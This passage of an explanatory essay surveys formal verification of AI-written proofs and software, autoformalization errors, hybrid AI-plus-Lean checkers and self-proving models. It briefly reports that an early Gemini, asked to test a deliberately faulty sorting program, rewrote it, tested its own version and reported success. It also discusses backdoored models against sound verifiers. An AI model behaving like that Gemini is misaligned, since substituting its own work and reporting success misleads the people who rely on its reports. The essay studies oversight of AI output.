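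Newer models translate much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which got 94.3% and 96.0% of them to compile without tools. GPT-5.2, judging alone this time, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own unaided translations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed GPT-5.2's 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer. Lean proofs showed that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

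These results do not give the new models' error rates, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate 626 school and competition problems that each have one correct answer, then looked for statements like the one about candies, where Lean accepts two answers. This flagged 1.8% of the problems, which is another lower bound on the error rate. The best models' error rate is probably far below the 27% of GPT-5.2's agent, at least on textbook and competition problems.

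### How well AI judges recognize a faithful statement

To test their two judges, Zhang and colleagues had three people grade 59 translations by Aristotle. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54 (91.5%). The judges accepted 46 translations, and the people confirmed 44 of those. They were less reliable when they rejected statements that compiled, since the people agreed with only 4 of these 7 rejections. An older scoring method agreed with the people on 45 translations.

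Experts are an imperfect standard for measuring an AI judge. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another too, with pairs of them agreeing on 76% to 91% of the translations. On 69 harder cases, where the statement compiled but GPT-5.2 had rejected it, pairs of reviewers showed little agreement beyond chance, with a kappa of only 0.12 to 0.27. In this group, Lean also confirmed two errors that the human majority had missed. One of these statements was false because it left out the assumption that a is at most b.

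A judge also becomes less useful as the translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Of all compiling statements, the judge rightly rejects e(1 − m) and wrongly rejects (1 − e)f. The share of its rejections that are right is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

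Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, about 79% of the rejections are correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, only about 8% are. In the second case, people get eleven false alarms for every real one and may stop reading them.

### Ways to check the statement

The most direct remedy is for a person to write, or at least approve, the formal statement and let the AI write only the proof. Comparator works this way. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so this takes much less effort than reading everything. Lee and colleagues had one mathematician prepare each exercise, often starting from an AI's draft, and another review it. They first rewrote each exercise as a self-contained claim, since textbooks often introduce an assumption pages earlier. They have finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises this way, and found this checking the slowest part of the project.

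People also make mistakes. One exercise asks for the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ, which is aₙ⁻¹…a₂⁻¹a₁⁻¹, with the factors in reverse order. A mathematician on the project wrote the Lean version with the inverses in their original order, and Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the error. An AI can therefore be useful for checking formal statements even if it can't be trusted to write them alone.

Small tests would have caught it too. Whoever writes a definition can run it on a few inputs with known answers, especially edge cases such as zero, an empty list or a matrix with no inverse. They can also prove consequences that a correct definition must have. With a correct definition of "prime number", for example, they should be able to prove in Lean that 2 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not.

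Attempting proofs that should fail is just as useful. If Lean can derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions alone, the theorem is vacuous. This check would have exposed the translation with 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. Lin and colleagues' test with two answers is another example. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a statement is faithful, because a wrong statement can have consistent assumptions and exactly one provable answer.

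Another option is to translate the statement twice and try to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of statements that their judges had accepted, with one statement in each pair also confirmed by an expert. Lean verified that 113 pairs were equivalent. For the other 70, the search ended without a proof, which doesn't mean that the statements differ. Two equivalent translations can also share a mistake, particularly if the models that produced them were trained on the same examples.

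Finally, an AI that hasn't seen the original can translate the formal statement back into English. "Let x be a natural number with 3<sup>x</sup> = 5" would alert most readers to a mistake. But back-translation can miss errors that come from definitions. The faulty theorem about matrices translates to "closed under products and inverses", which matches the textbook's wording even though Mathlib defines "inverse" differently.

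### Specifications of software

For a program, the formal statement is usually called a *specification*, and it rarely covers everything the program does. Lean-zip is a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. This theorem alone leaves much of the program's behavior unspecified, since a program that never compresses anything also satisfies it.

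The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been proved correct, then gave it to Claude with tools for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. About 106 million runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

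They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP files, which had no theorems and lay outside the specification. If the header of a 156-byte file listed several exabytes of data, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs and that belongs to the trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. When n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could then write far more than that.

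A specification can also be wrong about the part it does cover. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, the security company Symbolic Software alleges such an error in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen that uses formal verification. The error concerns ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step of the official standard multiplies a number y by 3,329, divides the result by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2<sup>d−1</sup>, before it divides and rounds down. Libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead, which is right for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 1, the standard gives 1,665 and the specification gives 2,496.

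Symbolic Software also found that the specification of encryption left out a conversion, so it added numbers in one encoding to numbers in another. In both places, the program itself followed the standard, so an attempt to fully prove that it matched its specification would have failed and exposed the mistakes. But Cryspen's build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, according to Symbolic Software, while the documentation listed this part of the library as verified. The critics overstate their case when they write that the two rounding formulas disagree on every input for each d that ML-KEM uses, because both formulas give 0 for d = 11 and y = 0.

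In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to an earlier set of findings by arguing that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, that the project documents which modules these are, and that nobody had yet found a bug in them. Bhargavan also mentions that the developers of an older library, HACL*, twice found errors in their specifications and had to change the code and proofs. The reply does not address the mismatches in ML-KEM because Symbolic Software published them in response to it. The critics' own paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), largely supports Bhargavan on where the problems are, since nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities it lists are in unverified code. Still, a user who read "verified" in the documentation would not have known that some of the proofs had never run.

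### One exact claim about 123 libraries

An accurate description of a proof can be much narrower than its headline. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length in the title. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

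- **The programs.** The theorems are about 239 small test programs that call the libraries. Their developers had written these programs for fuzzing.
- **The machine.** Each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system.
- **The inputs.** The theorems hold for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
- **The result.** The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a test that the programmer wrote into the code).

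The theorem could still be true if one of the libraries decoded images and turned every photograph upside down, because that is not a crash. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call, or programs that run several threads at once. Most laptops and phones have x86 or ARM processors, so they run different machine code from that in the proofs.

Within those limits, the claim is very strong. Each theorem covers more inputs than anyone could ever run, while the runs against lean-zip tried about 106 million. Claude also found and patched bugs, and the project took only a few weeks. Fuzz tests were a sensible choice because they already defined what must never happen, so nobody had to invent 123 specifications.

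The same choice leaves out errors that don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. An online shop that lets a customer use the same voucher twice has a logic bug. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect, and a proof can't rule them out until somebody has written down the rule they break.

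Richer specifications are possible, but they add to what people have to trust. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, for example that messages stay secret if someone steals the keys later. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, and people guided the writing of the specifications. Someone still has to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor's instructions and what "secure" means. Both this project and Claude's worked with machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as one reason for verifying x86 programs in the same way.

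### Which work can be stated formally

The proofs about Signal were possible because people had defined both the processor's instructions and the protocol. Other kinds of human work differ in how much of their subject anyone can pin down like this:

| Submission | What a formal checker could confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the definitions are the usual ones and whether the result matters |
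| Circuit | Two designs always give the same output | Whether the finished chip behaves like the design |
| Program | It meets its specification on a modeled machine | Whether the specification covers what its users need |
| Experiment | The published averages follow from the recorded data | Whether the instruments worked and the result holds elsewhere |
| Essay | A conclusion follows from premises that someone has isolated | Whether the premises are true and the reading is fair |
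| Policy advice | A recommendation follows from stated goals and forecasts | Whether the goals are right and the forecasts good |

Even in mathematics, some statements are hard to write in Lean. Lee and colleagues' textbook has exercises on drawing a regular 17-sided polygon with a ruler and compass, and nobody has yet fully described such drawings in Lean. Other exercises need definitions that Mathlib lacks. More work can fill these gaps, because mathematicians agree on what the words mean.

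An experiment is different because its subject exists independently of any definition. If a medical paper reports that a drug lowered patients' blood pressure by eight points on average, a checker can recompute the average from the table of measurements. It can't detect that a nurse misread the dial or that half the patients never took their pills. In policy advice, a checker can often confirm only the part that nobody disputes. Suppose an adviser recommends a lower speed limit because each kilometer per hour of reduction saves a certain number of lives, and these lives outweigh the lost time. Lean could confirm that the recommendation follows from these premises, but opponents will dispute how many lives it saves and what an hour of driving is worth.

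Formalizing such an argument can still help, because it forces the adviser to list every assumption. But if the checker accepts the proof, the whole argument may look more certain than it is. Unlike the checker, a learned judge also evaluates the premises, though it makes errors.

### Can formal guarantees reach the outside world?

Many people expect formal checking to spread now that AI can write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues that automatic theorem proving would let developers rule out security flaws instead of racing to patch them. Under Miranda's division of work, people check the question and a verifier checks the answer,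 so people could oversee far more than they could read. The projects of 2026 support much of this for software, although the trouble with libcrux shows that someone also has to make sure the checks run.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious goal, which is to obtain guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. Their design has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

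Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, objects to this plan in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. If a proof is about a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Nobody could write the specification, because biologists don't know what much of the human genome does.

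The talk also points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully analyze. This objection seems weaker. People never had to verify a SAT solver to trust its answers, and they could likewise demand a proof for each plan an AI proposes without analyzing the AI. The objection about the world model would still apply to each of those proofs.

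How much the gap between a formal statement and the real world matters depends on the subject. Engineers have measured how processors behave, so a model of the RISC-V instructions is a good guide to real chips, and people can use a list of assumptions like seL4's to decide what to test. There is no comparable model of how a city would respond to a new medicine, or a crowd to a rumor, so a proof about either would be only as reliable as the untested guesses behind it.

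Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doubts that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ordinary software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. And limiting an AI to answering questions doesn't stop a user from asking it which action to take next, carrying out the answer automatically, and repeating.

Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, who made the bet about a false Lean proof, take a middle position. They work on formal oversight of AI-written programs and think it can succeed, but warn that a proof may establish the wrong thing. They once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. Dougherty and von Hippel want better ways to find out what people need from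 a program and check that the specification matches, along with proof checkers that are harder to fool.

They also describe a problem that better provers won't remove. A theorem about source code is proved on the assumption that the hardware works correctly, but attackers have flipped bits in one row of memory by rapidly accessing the row next to it. To cover such an attack, the specification would have to describe the memory chip. Each added layer makes the theorem more realistic but gives people more to review. For Signal, the lines that someone has to trust already total about three times the length of Lean's kernel, without any description of the hardware.

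## Systems that pass AI judgments through a formal checker

A formal checker needs a formal statement, which most people can't write, and a learned judge can read anything but makes mistakes. A *hybrid checker* combines the two, with an AI doing part of the judging and a formal checker doing the rest. How far people can trust the result depends on which part the AI does. To find out, imagine that one component produces the worst possible output. If a later component would reject that output, the error leads at most to a false rejection or to no answer. If nothing would catch it, the error can lead to a false acceptance. Sorted this way, five common arrangements look like this:

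| The AI's part | What can cause a false acceptance | What can cause only a false rejection or no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formal statement that a person wrote | The statement, the kernel | The proof |
| Translating a person's argument | The translation, the kernel | The search for proofs |
| Voting on an answer, then translating and proving it | The translation, the model that checks it, the kernel | The vote, the search for a proof |
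| Rating proofs that the kernel has accepted | The statement, the kernel | The rating |
| Answering a question and convincing a fixed verifier | The verifier | The model |

The engineer's proposal to replace (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with a AND (b OR c) can go through all five. Suppose the engineer now adds this argument in words. If the old circuit outputs 1, then a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, so the new circuit outputs 1. If the new circuit outputs 1, then a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, so at least one of the old circuit's AND gates outputs 1, and so does the old circuit.

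### A person writes the statement and an AI proves it

In the simplest arrangement, the engineer writes the formal statement, an AI writes the proof, and Lean's kernel decides:

```
theorem same_output (a b c : Bool) :
    ((a && b) || (a && c)) = (a && (b || c)) := by
  cases a <;> cases b <;> cases c <;> rfl
```

The engineer wrote the first two lines, and the AI wrote the last, which has Lean check the eight cases. Comparator works this way too. As long as the kernel is sound, a careless or hostile AI can at worst cause a rejection. If the engineer had proposed the faulty circuit with XOR, no proof would exist, and the AI could most usefully return the input on which the circuits differ.

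This process does not use the engineer's own argument. Suppose the engineer had written that the circuits must be equivalent because both have three inputs. The reason is bad but the claim is true, so the AI would still find a proof and the kernel would accept it. That would be good enough for a chip maker, but not for a teacher who has to mark the argument.

### An AI translates the person's argument

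To judge the argument itself, a system has to translate it step by step. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe a system that does this for undergraduates taking linear algebra. The students write proofs in ordinary language and never need to read Lean:

1. A language model splits the proof into its smallest steps and labels each one. An assertion claims something new, while a declaration might introduce a variable or repeat a known fact.
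2. A translator, also a language model, turns each assertion into a separate Lean statement with the proof left blank.
3. A prover tries to prove each statement and uses Lean's error messages to try again. If it proves them all, it tries to combine them into a proof of the original problem.
4. Another model puts the Lean statements and any errors back into English. It never sees the student's text, so the student can compare what Lean checked with what they wrote.

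The engineer's argument would become a few short Lean statements, all of them provable. If the new circuit used XOR, one of the statements would be that a AND (b XOR c) is 1 whenever a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. That is false, so the prover would fail and the engineer would see an error message beside that step.

Guo and colleagues watched students use LeanSide in 23 sessions and collected 137 proofs. Experts found 56 of them fully correct, but LeanSide marked 11 of these as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the correct proofs. It did much better on single steps, rejecting only 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, but one rejected step is enough for it to reject a whole proof.

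Most of these rejections came from the prover's limited set of theorems or from details that students left unstated. To answer quickly, LeanSide used a fast prover with a prepared collection of small theorems suited to the expected solutions, which might not cover an unusual approach. A student might also write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices, which any reader would assume, and the translator could then treat them as ordinary numbers. Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce such errors.

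False acceptances were rarer, and none came from the kernel. The experts counted 117 wrong steps, and in 22 of them the translation did not match what the student had written. In 12 cases the translator had silently corrected a slip. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns), leaving two matrices with the wrong sizes to multiply. Lean rejects such a product even as a statement, so the translator kept editing the statement until it compiled, which removed the mistake. Lean could then prove the corrected step. LeanSide accepted only one of the wrong steps it translated faithfully, because it had labeled that step as repeating a known fact and doesn't check such steps.

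The system relies on the student to catch bad translations by showing them an English version of what Lean checked. Students judged the translations fairly well, agreeing with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it. But they looked first at steps with error messages, and in three cases they missed an unfaithful step, usually because it was marked green. An exam marker that used the same software without asking the student to confirm the translation would lose this safeguard.

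### Company rules as logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's replies with a company's rules, also translate text before checking it. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, the customer supplies a document, and the software breaks it into small units, translates them into formal logic, validates the translations and combines them into one model. The customer can then review and edit the resulting rules and variables. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI for finance, the product implements a method that writes such rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers like z3 and cvc5.

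In one of AWS's examples, an airline accepts spelling corrections to a passenger's name only by email and within 24 hours of purchase. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who bought a ticket 30 hours ago that they can still correct their name. The software has to extract two claims from the reply, that 30 hours have passed and that a correction is allowed. The solver then finds that these contradict the rule.

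If the setup process had mistranslated the rule as "within 24 hours of departure", the checks could approve wrong replies to every customer who asked. Misreading a single reply can also cause a false acceptance, but only of that reply. A bug in the solver, like the one TBTL found in cvc5, can cause false acceptances too. If the software can't express a reply using the rule's variables, the solver has nothing to check and the result should be no answer.

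The engineer could use such a product if the company's design manual stated which circuits may replace which. But the result would be only as good as the translation of the manual. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). That is a best-case figure, and it is weak evidence of how many incorrect responses get through. The main paper behind the product, An, Bayless and colleagues' *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, is not independent either, since nearly all its authors work at AWS. No outside measurement of the product's false acceptances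 appears to be public, so a company that wants to rely on the product should test it on replies known to be wrong.

### When Lean finds no proof

Unlike the airline's rules, most mathematics is too hard for a solver to settle every question. A system that translates mathematical work will often end up without a proof, and its designers have to decide what to make of that. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, study this for problems with a short final answer. The engineer's question has one if it asks on how many of the eight inputs the two circuits disagree. The correct answer is 0, and a system that uses Lean as a judge handles it in four stages:

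1. It extracts the final answer, 0, from the written solution.
2. It translates the problem and the answer into a Lean statement, such as "the number of inputs on which the circuits differ is 0".
3. Lean elaborates the statement, which fails if the statement is badly formed.
4. A prover searches for a proof.

Any of these stages can fail even when the answer is right. The translator may use a name that Lean's library doesn't contain, or the prover may run out of time. Bourigault and colleagues therefore treat an answer without a proof as unresolved, not wrong. To refute the answer, the system would have to prove the opposite or a different answer, using a translation that is also faithful.

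They tested the method on 378 competition problems. A small language model solved each problem 32 times, and they grouped the solutions by final answer, so that 1/2 and 0.5 counted as the same. The system then tried to prove the four most common answers. Lean proved at least one answer for only 28% of the problems. How often the most common proved answer was right depended heavily on how many of the 32 solutions had a proved answer:

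| Share of the 32 solutions whose answer Lean proved | Problems with a proof | Proved answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | about 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 96% |

The top three rows cover very few problems, but the pattern makes sense. When Lean proves an answer that only two of the 32 solutions gave, the most likely explanation is a bad translation. For one problem with the answer 129, the translator produced the statement that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. That is true whatever the problem asked, and Lean could also prove the same statement with 130 in place of 129. After one person examined 45 of the statements, Bourigault and colleagues estimated that only about 43% of the proved ones were faithful translations.

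Their selector, CovCal, therefore accepts a proved answer only if three numbers are high enough: the share of solutions whose answers became well-formed Lean statements, the share whose answers Lean proved, and the lead of the proved answer over the most common unproved one. Otherwise it gives no answer. They choose the cutoffs using problems with known answers, aiming for 95% confidence that at most 15% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

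The calculation is the same as for a journal that rechecks a sample of its acceptances. Since 0.85<sup>19</sup> is below 5%, 19 accepted answers without a mistake would be enough to approve one choice of cutoffs. But Bourigault and colleagues considered 125 choices, and one of them could look good by luck. A cautious correction divides the 5% by 125, which raises the requirement to 49 answers without a mistake. They had 151 problems for this step, and Lean could prove something for only about 42 of them, so they could not approve any cutoffs with this correction in any of the 20 random divisions of the data. When they first chose the cutoffs on separate problems, they had only one choice to test and could approve it in 12 of the 20 divisions.

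Improving the translator helped more than improving the statistics. With a model trained for Lean, the system proved an answer for 79% of the problems. The cautious method then succeeded in 17 of the 20 divisions, accepting answers to about 48% of the problems, and 98% of those answers were right. The guarantee covers only accepted answers, and only if future problems come from the same source as the test problems.

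Lean may not have contributed much here. The most common of the 32 answers was right 91% of the time. A rule that ignored Lean and accepted an answer only when the vote was clear enough gave answers to 89% of the problems, and 97% of those answers were right. A designer could calibrate that rule in the same way. The case for adding Lean is stronger where a popular answer is often wrong, but these problems were too easy to test that.

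### Models vote and a proof settles the matter

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses votes and proofs to train a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model attempts each problem eight times. A translator then writes up to eight Lean versions of the claim that the most common answer is correct, another language model picks one that it considers faithful, and a prover tries up to 16 times to prove it. If a proof succeeds, the attempts at the problem that gave the most common answer earn a reward and the others earn nothing.

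Suppose the question is how many inputs make the faulty XOR circuit disagree with the old one. The correct answer is 1, but five of the eight attempts might answer 0 because they miss the case where all three wires carry a 1. In a panel of learned judges, that majority could decide the outcome. Here it only determines which answer the prover works on, and a faithful translation of the claim that the answer is 0 has no proof. The wrong answer could earn a reward only if the translator also made a mistake, such as leaving out the inputs where b and c are both 1, and the model that checks the translation missed it.

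Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Chen and colleagues compared their checker with a language model that judged the answers directly:

| Judge | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and Lean proof | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| Language model | 24.1% | 3.9% |

They attribute the 15.5% to the translation and the model that checks it. This is plausible, because in a separate test about 12% of the statements that the checking model passed were unfaithful. Qwen2.5-72B, the language model in the comparison, is old, and a current judge would probably do better. Current translators are also better.

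One example asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. The correct answer is 1,152. The language model assumed without justification that x and y were equal, and misjudged the answer. The Lean proof uses the fact that three positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The numbers 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y add up to 72, so their product is at most 24³, or 13,824. That product is 12 times the original expression, so the maximum is 1,152, reached when x = 8 and y = 6. The example is unrepresentative, because the language model rarely rejected correct answers and mainly erred by accepting wrong ones.

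When the prover finds no proof, the training procedure slightly lowers the reward for the most common answer and redistributes reward among the others according to their popularity. This treats a missing proof as weak evidence against an answer, which Bourigault and colleagues warn against. It can be reasonable in training, where an unfair penalty is small and one of many. A model from the Qwen2.5 family averaged 43.9% on nine benchmarks with the penalty, but only 34.2% when the unproved majority answer was rewarded instead. The higher score equaled that of a model that Chen and colleagues trained with the true answers. The penalty would be harder to justify in grading, where a student could get a lower mark because a prover ran out of time.

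### A learned judge rates what the kernel cannot see

The kernel can also check a proof before a reviewer judges its quality. The AI's eight-case proof about the engineer's circuits is correct, but a mathematician might still ask for a revision, because Lean's library, Mathlib, already contains the law for factoring out *a*, and one line citing it would be enough. Mathlib's volunteer reviewers make many such requests, and AI systems now produce valid proofs faster than people can review them.

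*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) uses a language model to score proofs that the kernel has already checked for correctness. The model scores each proof from 1 to 10 on five other qualities: whether it uses what the library offers, whether it uses automatic tactics well, how clear its structure is, how well the theorem is stated, and whether it follows Mathlib's conventions. The model can search the library as it was when the author submitted the proof. In one case it found an existing theorem that the author had proved again, and the version Mathlib eventually accepted was a single line.

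To test the judge, Caldwell collected 218 pairs of proofs from Mathlib's records, each containing an author's first version and the version Mathlib accepted after review. The judge scored each version separately, with no information about the other, and agreed with the reviewers if it gave the accepted version the higher score. Random guessing would agree half the time. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed on 80.8% of the pairs and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 63.5%. Sonnet had also helped select the pairs by looking for significant differences between versions, which may have given it an advantage.

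These judges are too unreliable to use alone. When Caldwell reran the same judge on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. The test is also easier than a reviewer's job in one respect, because one version in each pair was known to be better, while a reviewer has to decide whether a single proof is good enough.

The order of the two checks limits the damage a judge's errors can do, though. A judge that is too harsh can reject a good proof, and one that is too lenient can let a clumsy proof into the library, but neither can make a false theorem pass as long as no score can overrule the kernel. A judge that looks at how a theorem is stated might also notice a badly chosen definition, which the kernel can't do. That makes it an extra safeguard for faithfulness, but Caldwell's figures don't show how well it works, since they measure agreement with reviewers about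 quality in general.

### A model learns to convince a fixed verifier

In the arrangements so far, a proof is a text that a program reads from beginning to end. An *interactive proof* lets the checker, called the verifier, ask the author questions. Suppose someone claims that two colas taste different, but the tester can't tell them apart. The tester secretly flips a coin to choose which cola to pour, then asks the claimant which it is. If the colas are identical, the claimant can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the tester can be confident that the colas differ.

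Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training models to succeed in such exchanges. A *self-proving model* receives a question x, gives an answer y, and then has to convince a verifier V that y is correct. People write V by hand and prove two things about it:

- **Completeness.** Some honest prover can always convince V of the correct answer, whatever the question.
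- **Soundness.** If y is wrong, then no prover can make V accept it with a probability greater than s, the *soundness error*.

With the colas, s is one half for a single round and about one in a million for 20.

The soundness condition covers every possible prover, including one that has read V's code and has unlimited computing power. The trained model is one of these provers, so soundness does not depend on how it was trained, whether it understands the question, or whether its maker planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor could make the model give wrong answers or fail to prove right ones, but V would still reject the wrong ones with a probability of at least 1 − s. This guarantee depends only on V, which must be a correct program, run on a trustworthy machine, for the question the person meant to ask.

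Nobody can guarantee that training will succeed on every question, so Amit and colleagues measure how often V accepts the model's answers on average. If V accepts its answers to a share β of typical questions, the model is β-self-proving. At least a share β − s of its answers must then be correct, since V accepts wrong answers to at most a share s of questions. A user doesn't have to rely on this average, because V also checks each answer.

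They tried this with a very small language model that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a single message with the same kind of witness as in the earlier example of a certifying program, such as 12 = 3 × 84 − 4 × 60. The verifier asks no questions and its soundness error is zero. Training worked better with some methods than with others:

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
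|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Copying proofs that V accepts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards whenever V accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Copying proofs along with the steps that lead to them | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the method in the second row, more than a third of the model's answers were correct but came without a valid proof, so V rejected them. These false rejections show that proving an answer can be much harder than giving it. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to compute the divisor, removed most of these rejections. The rewards also helped, but they work only if the model already succeeds sometimes, because it learns nothing from attempts that V rejects.

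For the engineer, V could be the LRAT checker that verifies a SAT solver's work. A model would read the two circuits and answer "equivalent", with a refutation of the miter, or "different", with an input on which the outputs differ. Amit and colleagues point out that AI systems that write Lean proofs fit the same definition, with Lean's kernel as the verifier. Their method needs a separate model for each kind of question. More fundamentally, it needs a verifier, and nobody knows how to write one for an essay or for a proof in ordinary English.

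Where a verifier exists, it can be much faster than the prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on using interactive proofs for AI safety, describes *doubly efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover needs a practical amount of time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the question. These proofs are sound even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. The paper also describes interactive arguments, a weaker kind of system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Anyone who uses an interactive argument to check a very capable AI has to be confident that the AI's computing power is within that limit.

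Some researchers keep the exchange of questions and answers but use a language model as the verifier, which lets them apply it to any subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that soundness and completeness no longer hold automatically, since the verifier may miss a flawed argument or object to a good one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes a similar problem with human verifiers, who get tired, whereas the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Because its verifier can err, *Trust but Verify* makes no formal guarantee and instead measures whether the answers the verifier accepts are more accurate than those it rejects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the difference nearly disappeared because the verifier didn't know enough about the subjects to tell a good argument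 from a bad one.

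## What an acceptance entitles one to believe

An acceptance is evidence of correctness only if correct submissions are more likely to receive it than wrong ones. How confident a person should be after an acceptance also depends on the share of submissions that were correct. This applies to both learned judges and hybrid checkers, so a reader can compare them with the same calculation.

### Counting the acceptances

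In an invented example, a learned judge receives 1,000 submissions, 200 of them correct. It accepts 95% of the correct submissions and 5% of the wrong ones, so 190 of its 230 acceptances are right. Then authors find out what gets accepted and revise their wrong submissions until half of them pass while still wrong. The judge still accepts 95% of the correct submissions, but now only 190 of its 590 acceptances are right.

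A hybrid checker translates the original 1,000 submissions into Lean and looks for proofs. It proves 120 of the correct ones. It also accepts 8 wrong ones, because the translator turned them into statements that happen to be provable.

| Checker | Correct submissions accepted, out of 200 | Wrong submissions accepted, out of 800 | Share of acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | 190 | 40 | 83% |
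| The same judge, after authors tune their work to it | 190 | 400 | 32% |
| Hybrid | 120 | 8 | 94% |

In general, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a submission is correct by a/b, where a is the share of correct submissions that the checker accepts and b is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Before any verdict, the odds are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. For the judge, a/b is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the odds become 19 to 4. Tuning cuts this factor to 1.9. For the hybrid, the factor is 0.60/0.01, or 60, so the odds become 15 to 1.

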